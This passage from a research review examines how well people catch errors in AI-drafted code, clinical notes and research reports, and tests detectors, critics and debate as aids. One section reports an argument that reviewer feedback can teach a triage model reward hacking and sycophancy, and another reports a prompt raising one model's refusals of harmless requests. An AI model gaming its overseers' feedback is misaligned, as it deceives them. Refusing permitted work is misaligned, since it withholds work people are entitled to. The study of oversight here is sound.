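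The second reading is more plausible for moral errors than for bugs. A bug can crash a program and prompt complaints. If a change to a booking system quietly puts customers without a smartphone at the back of the queue, the program still runs without errors and the developers have no reason to revert it. A flat revert rate is therefore some evidence about bugs but almost none about harms of this kind. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so its speed of change is not typical.

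Thin human review also occurs outside this company. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. The people who took part often told the agent what to do next instead of evaluating its work. Duma and colleagues warn against using the number of reviews as a measure of human oversight.

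*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved changes written with AI faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote without AI. Contributors who know a project least would seem to need the most review, though they may also have been making simpler changes.

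### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Edits show where reviewers direct their effort. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts of 200 clinical notes with the versions that 73 clinicians signed. They sorted 713 edited passages by content, allowing more than one category per passage. Of these passages, 40.0% concerned tests, procedures and other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication, 25.9% diagnoses, and 17.8% social circumstances, such as where a patient lives and with whom. In 4.1%, the edit changed how certain a statement sounded.

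Many of these edits replaced one specific detail with another, for example "one pump" of a drug with "500 mg". A clinician who was in the room can supply such details quickly. Unlike the emergency physicians in Seoul, who mostly seem to have trimmed the drafts, these clinicians also added material. But they often shortened, moved or removed social details, including accounts of how patients would get transport. Guo and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a trade-off between completeness and a manageable length.

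The trade-off matters morally because the details that make a note long can also show who a decision will burden. A doctor who recommends daily hospital visits needs to know that the patient's daughter would miss shifts at work to drive the patient there. If reviewers prioritise drug doses over such facts, a note can become more accurate but less useful for moral judgment.

However, edit logs don't record the errors that clinicians missed. The 4.1% for certainty could mean that few drafts sounded too certain, or that many did and clinicians let them pass. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, so some edits may have introduced errors. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. Calculating catch rates from the edits would require a separate audit of the errors in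 each draft, like the one the Seoul researchers did.

A reviewer's corrections can also be lost before the document is used. Hopkins describes a Florida case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. A lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed invented legal authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected version was filed anyway. Long documents that pass through many versions and hands offer more opportunities for this mistake.

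### Audits of AI research reports

Several companies sell "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Unlike clinical notes, these reports often advise people on what to think or do. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited such systems by splitting each answer into separate statements. For debate questions, a language model labelled each statement as for, against or neutral. It also checked whether the sources the system listed supported each statement.

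An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it included statements on both sides. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions, compared with 63.1% for YouChat and 94.8% for Copilot. The listed sources did not support 74.6% of YouChat's statements and 97.5% of Perplexity's. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

The test for one-sidedness is crude. It would pass a report with forty pages for a policy and one sentence against it, even though the report might weigh the interests very badly. It would also fail a report that took the correct side of a settled question, and it can't detect false balance, because a falsely balanced report always has statements on both sides.

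An unsupported statement may be true but come from a source that the system didn't list. The language model's verdicts on support also correlated at only 0.62 with those of human checkers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The audit dates from September 2025. The products have changed since then, and newer ones may do better, but errors would have to be far less common before a reviewer could rely on the citations without checking them.

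Spot checks can readily show that a report is unreliable in general, but they usually miss a single false statement on which its recommendation depends. If 40% of a report's citations fail, a reviewer who checks 10 of them at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But if the recommendation depends on one false premise among 200 statements, a random check of 10 statements has only a 5% chance of including it.

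### Letting an AI system choose what people read

An organisation with too much to read can have an AI system decide which items need human attention. Committees that approve research on people could use one to triage proposals by how much ethical scrutiny they need. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* argues that human review of such a system can make matters worse.

Because a system can't observe ethical principles directly, the paper argues, it relies on observable proxies, which can differ from what the committee cares about. For example, it might treat a signed consent form as evidence that participants understood the study. The committee's reviewers are supposed to notice when a proxy misleads the system, but their reactions also serve as feedback for it. If they usually approve proposals with neatly worded forms, the system can learn to favour neat wording.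 The reviewers then see rankings that match their habits, so they trust the rankings more and correct them less. The paper names four resulting dangers: invented content, over-reliance, reward hacking (scoring well on the feedback without doing the task well) and sycophancy (telling reviewers what they want to hear).

The paper offers reasoning but no measurements, and the strength of its argument depends on whether reviewers' decisions influence the system. A committee that never adjusts its model to past approvals would avoid much of the feedback problem, although its members could still rely on the rankings too much. The argument is strongest for omissions, because reviewers may correct a proposal that the system wrongly sends them but get no chance to correct one that it wrongly marks as routine.

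### Rare errors

If triage works fairly well, the proposals it marks as routine will contain few serious faults. This makes them harder to spot-check, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Wolfe and colleagues brought the problem to psychologists' attention in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers looking out for hazards.

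Rare targets affect searchers in at least two ways. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers become less ready to report a target, so their catch rate and false-alarm rate both fall. They also decide sooner that nothing is there and look at fewer objects in each image. A reviewer of routine reports might similarly skim more pages and accept more questionable passages.

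However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The comparison with baggage screening is also imperfect, because screeners know what a knife looks like, while someone reviewing for moral errors may not know what kind of error to expect. Still, reviewing a report is more like screening images than like older vigilance experiments, in which people waited for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, which is also true of a report.

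Not all moral errors are rare. In the philosophers' tests, AI answers left out relevant considerations far more often than they gave harmful advice. Rarity should therefore affect the search for dangerous recommendations more than the search for omissions. But reviewers judge how common errors are from the ones they notice or hear about, so a manager who has missed nearly every omitted stakeholder will think such omissions are rare and may look for them less.

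### Length, rarity, time pressure and trust

Long outputs usually change several things at once, and any of them could lower the catch rate.

| Possible cause | Why reviewers would miss more | How an experiment could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | They have to find and connect distant passages | Vary the number of pages, but keep errors per page and minutes per page the same |
| Rarity | They expect to find nothing, so they stop sooner and object less | Vary the share of faulty items, but keep their length the same |
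| Time pressure | They read less of each item, or read it faster | Vary only the minutes allowed |
| Trust | They believe that the system, or another checker, has got it right | Vary only what reviewers know about the system's record |

The baggage-screening experiments isolate the effect of rarity more cleanly than the observations of people working with AI do. After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers had been working longer, had seen a smaller share of dangerous commands, may have wanted to finish, and had watched the agent behave well 50 times. Any of these four differences could have contributed to the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

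The software company's figures have the same weakness. While each reviewer's load doubled, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and developers gained experience with the tools. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month reduces some of these effects. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were no less likely than others to receive a human review. The AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers who trusted AI work more than human work would probably comment less and merge faster.

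*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in AI developers' public projects, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%.

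This suggests that the missing reviews are due more to the volume of work from a few prolific contributors than to AI authorship itself. Volume can't be the whole explanation, because people reviewed only about half of the fleet operators' changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Colleagues may already have trusted these contributors, or the contributors may have worked on projects with looser rules.

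These comparisons also don't rule out trust in another checker as a reason for the silent approvals. By the end of the study at the software company, an automated reviewer had examined most pull requests, and a person who saw that it had no objections might reasonably have looked less closely. The records can't show whether the silent approvals came from that trust or from a lack of time, and giving reviewers more time would help only with the second.

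## Trials of methods for exposing hidden moral errors

Extra time helps only reviewers who know what to look for, so researchers have tested ways to give reviewers, or the AI systems that check drafts for them, specific things to check. Most of these trials used medical notes or factual claims, and several had no human reviewers.

### Turning an absence into a question

"Is anything missing?" gives a reviewer nothing to look at, but anyone can answer "Does the note record the allergy?" by searching for it. Fox and colleagues built two detectors on this idea. Both list the facts that a medical consultation established and then check the note for each one. The more elaborate detector works in four steps:

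1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the rest.
3. The judge decides, fact by fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The detector flags the note if any fact with the grade "critical" is absent.

The simpler detector uses a single prompt that tells one model to do the listing and checking and then score the note out of 10. The detector flags any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

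| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Share of notes with a critical omission that it flags | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Share of sound notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | about $0.05 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs less, but a reviewer who sees its flag knows only to reread the note. The other detector names the missing fact, so the reviewer can resolve the flag quickly. Neither finds most omissions. Both also depend on checking the list item by item, because supplying the list alone helps little. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score ranked the faulty note below its sound copy in 57% of pairs. Adding the list to the judge's prompt raised this to 63%, while asking for a separate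 verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

Averaging those verdicts loses much of the gain, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, an average score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

The separate-step detector is also poor at finding false statements, because adding an invented fact doesn't remove any listed fact. An organisation using it would need another check for false statements.

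### Remedies that changed little

Fox and colleagues also tried simpler changes to ordinary AI judges. The table shows how the flag rates changed in one comparison of each kind.

| Change | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | 9.6% → 40.3% | 8.9% → 31.8% |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | 40.3% → 42.3% | 31.8% → 32.1% |
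| Add an instruction to report omissions | 13.1% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| Let software rewrite the prompt | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |

Asking about completeness mostly made the judge more likely to object. The instruction to report omissions did help, without increasing false alarms, but the judge still wrongly flagged one in eight sound notes.

Automatic rewriting failed, but other searches might have succeeded if the judge had been given more room to reason. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check each one, but the judge had almost no room to reason and could not carry out the instruction. Once the researchers allowed more reasoning, that prompt became the single-prompt detector.

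### Omissions that both detectors miss

Both detectors fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The separate-step detector flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. In 55 of 61 such cases, the remaining mention was under a different heading.

The check is part of the problem, because the truthful answer to "Does the note contain this fact?" is yes. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this. In the bus case, the manager would ask whether the memo's list of harms includes the patients, so a remark about carers in the background section would no longer count.

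The detectors also behaved differently outside the laboratory. On 261 notes from commercial products, the separate-step detector flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those without one. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, or 32.2% and 5.2% with a stricter threshold. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier audit missed. An organisation would therefore have to test a detector on its own documents before trusting the flags.

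### A list of people for the bus memo

The same method can expose an omitted stakeholder. The manager has no transcript to take the list from, but can build the list by asking how people relate to the bus line.

| Question | People it brings to mind | Does the memo say what closure would do to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the line? | Night riders | Only in minutes |
| Who would get the buses instead? | Daytime riders | Only in minutes |
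| Who works on the line? | Drivers and cleaners | No |
| Who depends on the people who use it? | Patients, children, employers | No |

The last question exposes the omission. A manager who stopped after the third would have a list that left out patients and, believing the check was complete, might trust the memo more than before.

The method's main limit is that it can expose the omission of an affected group only if the manager's list includes that group. In a test on invented consultations, the model that listed facts recovered 646 of the 650 that people had written down, because the transcripts contained them. But no document lists everyone a bus closure affects. If the manager's list includes the patients 60% of the time, and the check works 90% of the time when it does, the method exposes the omission 54% of the time. A perfect check would raise this only to 60%. A second list from someone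 with different knowledge, such as a driver who talks to the night riders, would help more.

The list should also come from the decision, not the memo. Fox and colleagues hid the note from the model that listed the facts so that gaps in the note could not carry over into the list.

### Requiring six affected parties

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested prompts that require a model to list who is affected before it gives advice. Their basic prompt asks for five sections: who is deciding, who is affected and what they could lose or gain, the consequences at least two steps ahead, what remains uncertain, and what to do.

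One trial compared a five-section prompt with a simple instruction to think step by step, using four models and 100 everyday moral dilemmas. With the simple instruction, 15% to 31% of answers named at most one affected party, and 50% to 72% expressed no uncertainty. With the five-section prompt, the first rate fell to at most 1.2% and the second to between 1% and 24%.

The answers also became longer, up to about seven times as long for some models. Length explains part of the improvement. A prompt that asked for a detailed answer from every relevant perspective, with a similar limit on length, reduced the share of answers that named at most one party to 3% or less. But three of the four models still named more parties with the five-section prompt. One model also refused 23.6% of a set of harmless requests, up from 13.6%.

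Cooper and Velásquez then had another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly. The best version requires at least six affected parties, with at least one specific uncertainty about each, and suggests looking for people in the background and future generations. With this version, three of the four models named an average of 6.6 to 7.8 parties, up from 5.0 to 5.7 with the basic prompt. The fourth model's average fell from 7.2 to 6.9. The answers were shorter than with the basic prompt because the new version also limited the description of what each party had at stake to one sentence.

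These results show that models can meet a quota. AI judges counted the parties and uncertainties in the answers, and the rewriting process rewarded prompts whose answers contained more of them. No human raters took part, and the study did not test whether the extra parties mattered or the advice improved. A bus memo could name six parties (daytime riders, night riders, drivers, taxi firms, taxpayers and the transport authority) and still omit the patients.

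Requiring the model to state its uncertainties may do more good than the quota. It might write, for example, that it doesn't know why the night riders travel at that hour. A manager who looked into this would soon find the carers and, through them, the patients.

### Models as ethics advocates

Another approach has one model raise ethical objections to another's work. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, had a model draft ethical requirements for a piece of software. A second model criticised the wording, and a third, the ethics advocate, looked for problems affecting each stakeholder. The first model revised its draft after each round of criticism, and a fourth model wrote up the result.

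They tested this on an app that translates Saudi Sign Language and a system that detects fake reviews in Arabic. For each, they spent about half an hour interviewing one researcher who had worked on the topic, and used the resulting list of requirements as the standard. They also ran the same model with a single prompt and no advocate.

| | Requirements from the interview | Found with the advocate | Found with a single prompt |
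|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language app | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Fake review detector | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 14 |

On these counts, the advocate made no difference. The paper's conclusion gives 81% for the advocate and 75% for the single prompt, but those figures seem to count outputs separately even when they match the same requirement. The advocate added 16 relevant points that neither the researcher nor the single prompt had raised, while the single prompt added 5 of its own.

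Both approaches missed a requirement that people who appear in the app's training videos sign a consent form. One run of the single prompt produced a request for videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, so that the app would work for them too. This request did not appear consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt, and the advocate's version lacked it. Yamani and colleagues analysed only one run of each system, so the small differences between the approaches could easily be due to chance. The inconsistency is also a reason to generate a list several times and combine the results.

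### Long lists and important items

A longer list is more likely to include the missing item, but only up to a point. In the trials by Fox and colleagues, a judge that checked about 25 items per consultation ranked 65% of pairs correctly, and one that checked about 62 facts ranked 82% correctly. But on another set of notes, a judge that checked 62 facts did hardly better than one that checked 39.

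Long lists produce many false alarms when every missing item counts as an error. The judge with 62 facts flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, because no real note records everything. When the separate-step detector flagged missing facts of moderate importance as well as critical ones, its catch rate rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 35.7%, and d′ fell from about 1.24 to 0.59.

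It therefore seems best to use a long list to search for omissions but object only to the serious ones. The manager could list everyone the closure might affect, mark those who could be seriously harmed, and insist only that the memo address them. But reviewers may disagree about which omissions are serious. A physician who rechecked ten facts that the detector had treated as critical at first agreed that one was critical, and after considering the context agreed about six. All ten were at least clinically important.

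None of these trials tested whether people make better decisions with a longer list. If a memo gave thirty groups one sentence each, reviewers could overlook the patients among the café owners and taxi drivers. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers memos that name 6, 12 or 24 groups, one of them facing serious harm, then asking them which groups should have most influenced the decision.

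### Writing a list before reading

If reviewers list the people to consider before they open the memo, the memo can't influence whom they list. None of the trials described here compared this approach with reading the memo first, but three of them provide suggestive evidence.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had not shared a critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four people, pulling their opinions towards its own, and reviewers who record their views before reading a critique might resist this better. But the trial involved only one paper and four people, so the closer ratings could be a coincidence.

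Recording a view first is not enough to protect people from bad advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to an AI adviser. In the 140 conversations where the person started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, people kept the right answer only 49% of the time. However, writing down "true" or "false" is a much smaller commitment than writing down who depends on a night bus. Everyone also recorded an answer first, so the study can't show whether doing so helped a little.

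The emergency physicians in Seoul had written their own notes before they edited the AI drafts, yet their edits left the drafts slightly less complete. They may not have compared the drafts with their notes. A list made before reading probably helps only if the reviewer checks every item on it afterward.

### AI critics and false flags

An AI critic points out possible flaws and leaves the reviewer to judge them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that trained critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with critics reported fewer of these than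 the critics did alone.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One described a major issue that only the AI had raised. Another found the AI reviews very good on technical matters, but thought that some points in the human reviews could come only from years of experience. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) summarises the study's less favourable findings: the AI reviewers raised many of the same issues as one another and were too critical of minor points. Five AI critics may therefore find little more than one would, so an organisation that wants a wider range of objections may need to consult different people.

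*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* argues that as criticism becomes easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding which objections the evidence supports. How much work this takes depends on how common the error is. Suppose an AI critic checks bus memos for the omission of a seriously affected group. It flags 36.9% of the memos with this error and 6.2% of those without it, the same rates as the single-prompt detector had on medical notes. If 50 of 100 memos have the error, the critic raises about 18 justified flags and 3 false ones. If only 5 do, it raises about 2 justified flags and 6 false ones, and a manager who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop reading the flags.

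Critics can also help with errors of commission whose harm lies in what a sentence implies. Chen and colleagues trained models to work out which actions an immoral reply suggests, what would follow and which moral values this would violate, and then to correct the reply using that diagnosis. They report better corrections than with several other methods, but they used small models and no human reviewers, so the trial doesn't show whether such a diagnosis would help a person.

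### Debate on contested claims

A reviewer who can't check a claim directly can have two models argue about it. In the COVID-19 study, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. They debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the human judge could question both. For comparison, judges also talked to a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage was clear for people with mainstream views about COVID-19 but not statistically significant for sceptics.

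*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The judges assessed claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. A single adviser did not improve accuracy.

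Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. An organisation that replaced the human judge with a model to save time might therefore lose the benefit of debate. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes. At that rate, checking a memo with 20 factual claims would take almost four hours, so debate makes sense only for the few claims that decide the outcome.

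Neither study included a moral question. Debate seems well suited to exposing a false factual premise, because the side that wants to keep the bus line has a reason to find the ridership records. That side would also have a reason to mention the patients, though nobody has tested whether debaters bring up omitted stakeholders. An open moral question has no correct answer for the judge to move towards. If the question is settled, debate still gives each side an equal advocate, which is how false balance arises in journalism. The judges in these trials did move towards the truth, but the researchers did not ask them how divided they thought the experts were.

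### Stated weights and assumptions

To expose skewed weighing, an organisation could require every recommendation to end with the weights and facts it depends on. The bus memo would have to list the equal weight it gives every minute, the weight at which its advice reverses, and the 40% fall in ridership. The manager could reject the weight and look up the figure without first having to discover them.

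None of the trials described here tested whether this helps reviewers, but some show what models do when asked for similar information. When Cooper and Velásquez removed the section on uncertainty from their prompt, the answers of the one model they tested lost nearly all the additional uncertainty. Models therefore seem to state such things when specifically asked, but tend not to otherwise.

The ethics advocates sometimes left a marked blank where they lacked a number, such as the largest acceptable difference between groups. The reviewer can then see where someone has to make a choice. At other times they filled in a number, such as a 72-hour deadline for answering appeals, which looks precise but may be no better than a guess. A stated weight can be just as arbitrary, and its only advantage is that the reviewer can see it.

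It may also have had no effect on the advice. The manager can check by changing the weight in the prompt and seeing whether the recommendation reverses at the point given in the memo. This is a version of the changed-factor test.

Researchers could give reviewers the same skewed memo, with or without a statement of how much weight it gives each consideration, and count how often the reviewers object. They would also need to test sound memos, because seeing the weights might prompt reviewers to object even when the weights are reasonable.

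### The best evidence for each kind of error

In the table, "none" means that no trial described here tested the method on that kind of error or in that way. Other researchers may have done so.

| Kind of error | Method | Trial result | Moral task | People who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | AI critic | Found flaws that human reviewers missed, but objected too much to minor points | None with human reviewers | 45 scientists |
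| Error of omission | Listing, then checking each item | Flagged 24.6% of faulty notes with 2.7% false alarms, or 36.9% with 6.2% | None | None as reviewers |
| Omission of a stakeholder | A prompt that requires six parties | Three of four models named more parties | Everyday dilemmas | None |
| Skewed weighing | Stated weights | None | None | None |
| False factual premise | Debate | Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in one study and from 41.3% to 57.6% in another | None | 68 in one study, some of 507 in the other |
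| False balance | Debate | None | None | None |
| Rationalization | Changed-factor test | Revealed influences that models' explanations left out | A few cases | None as reviewers |
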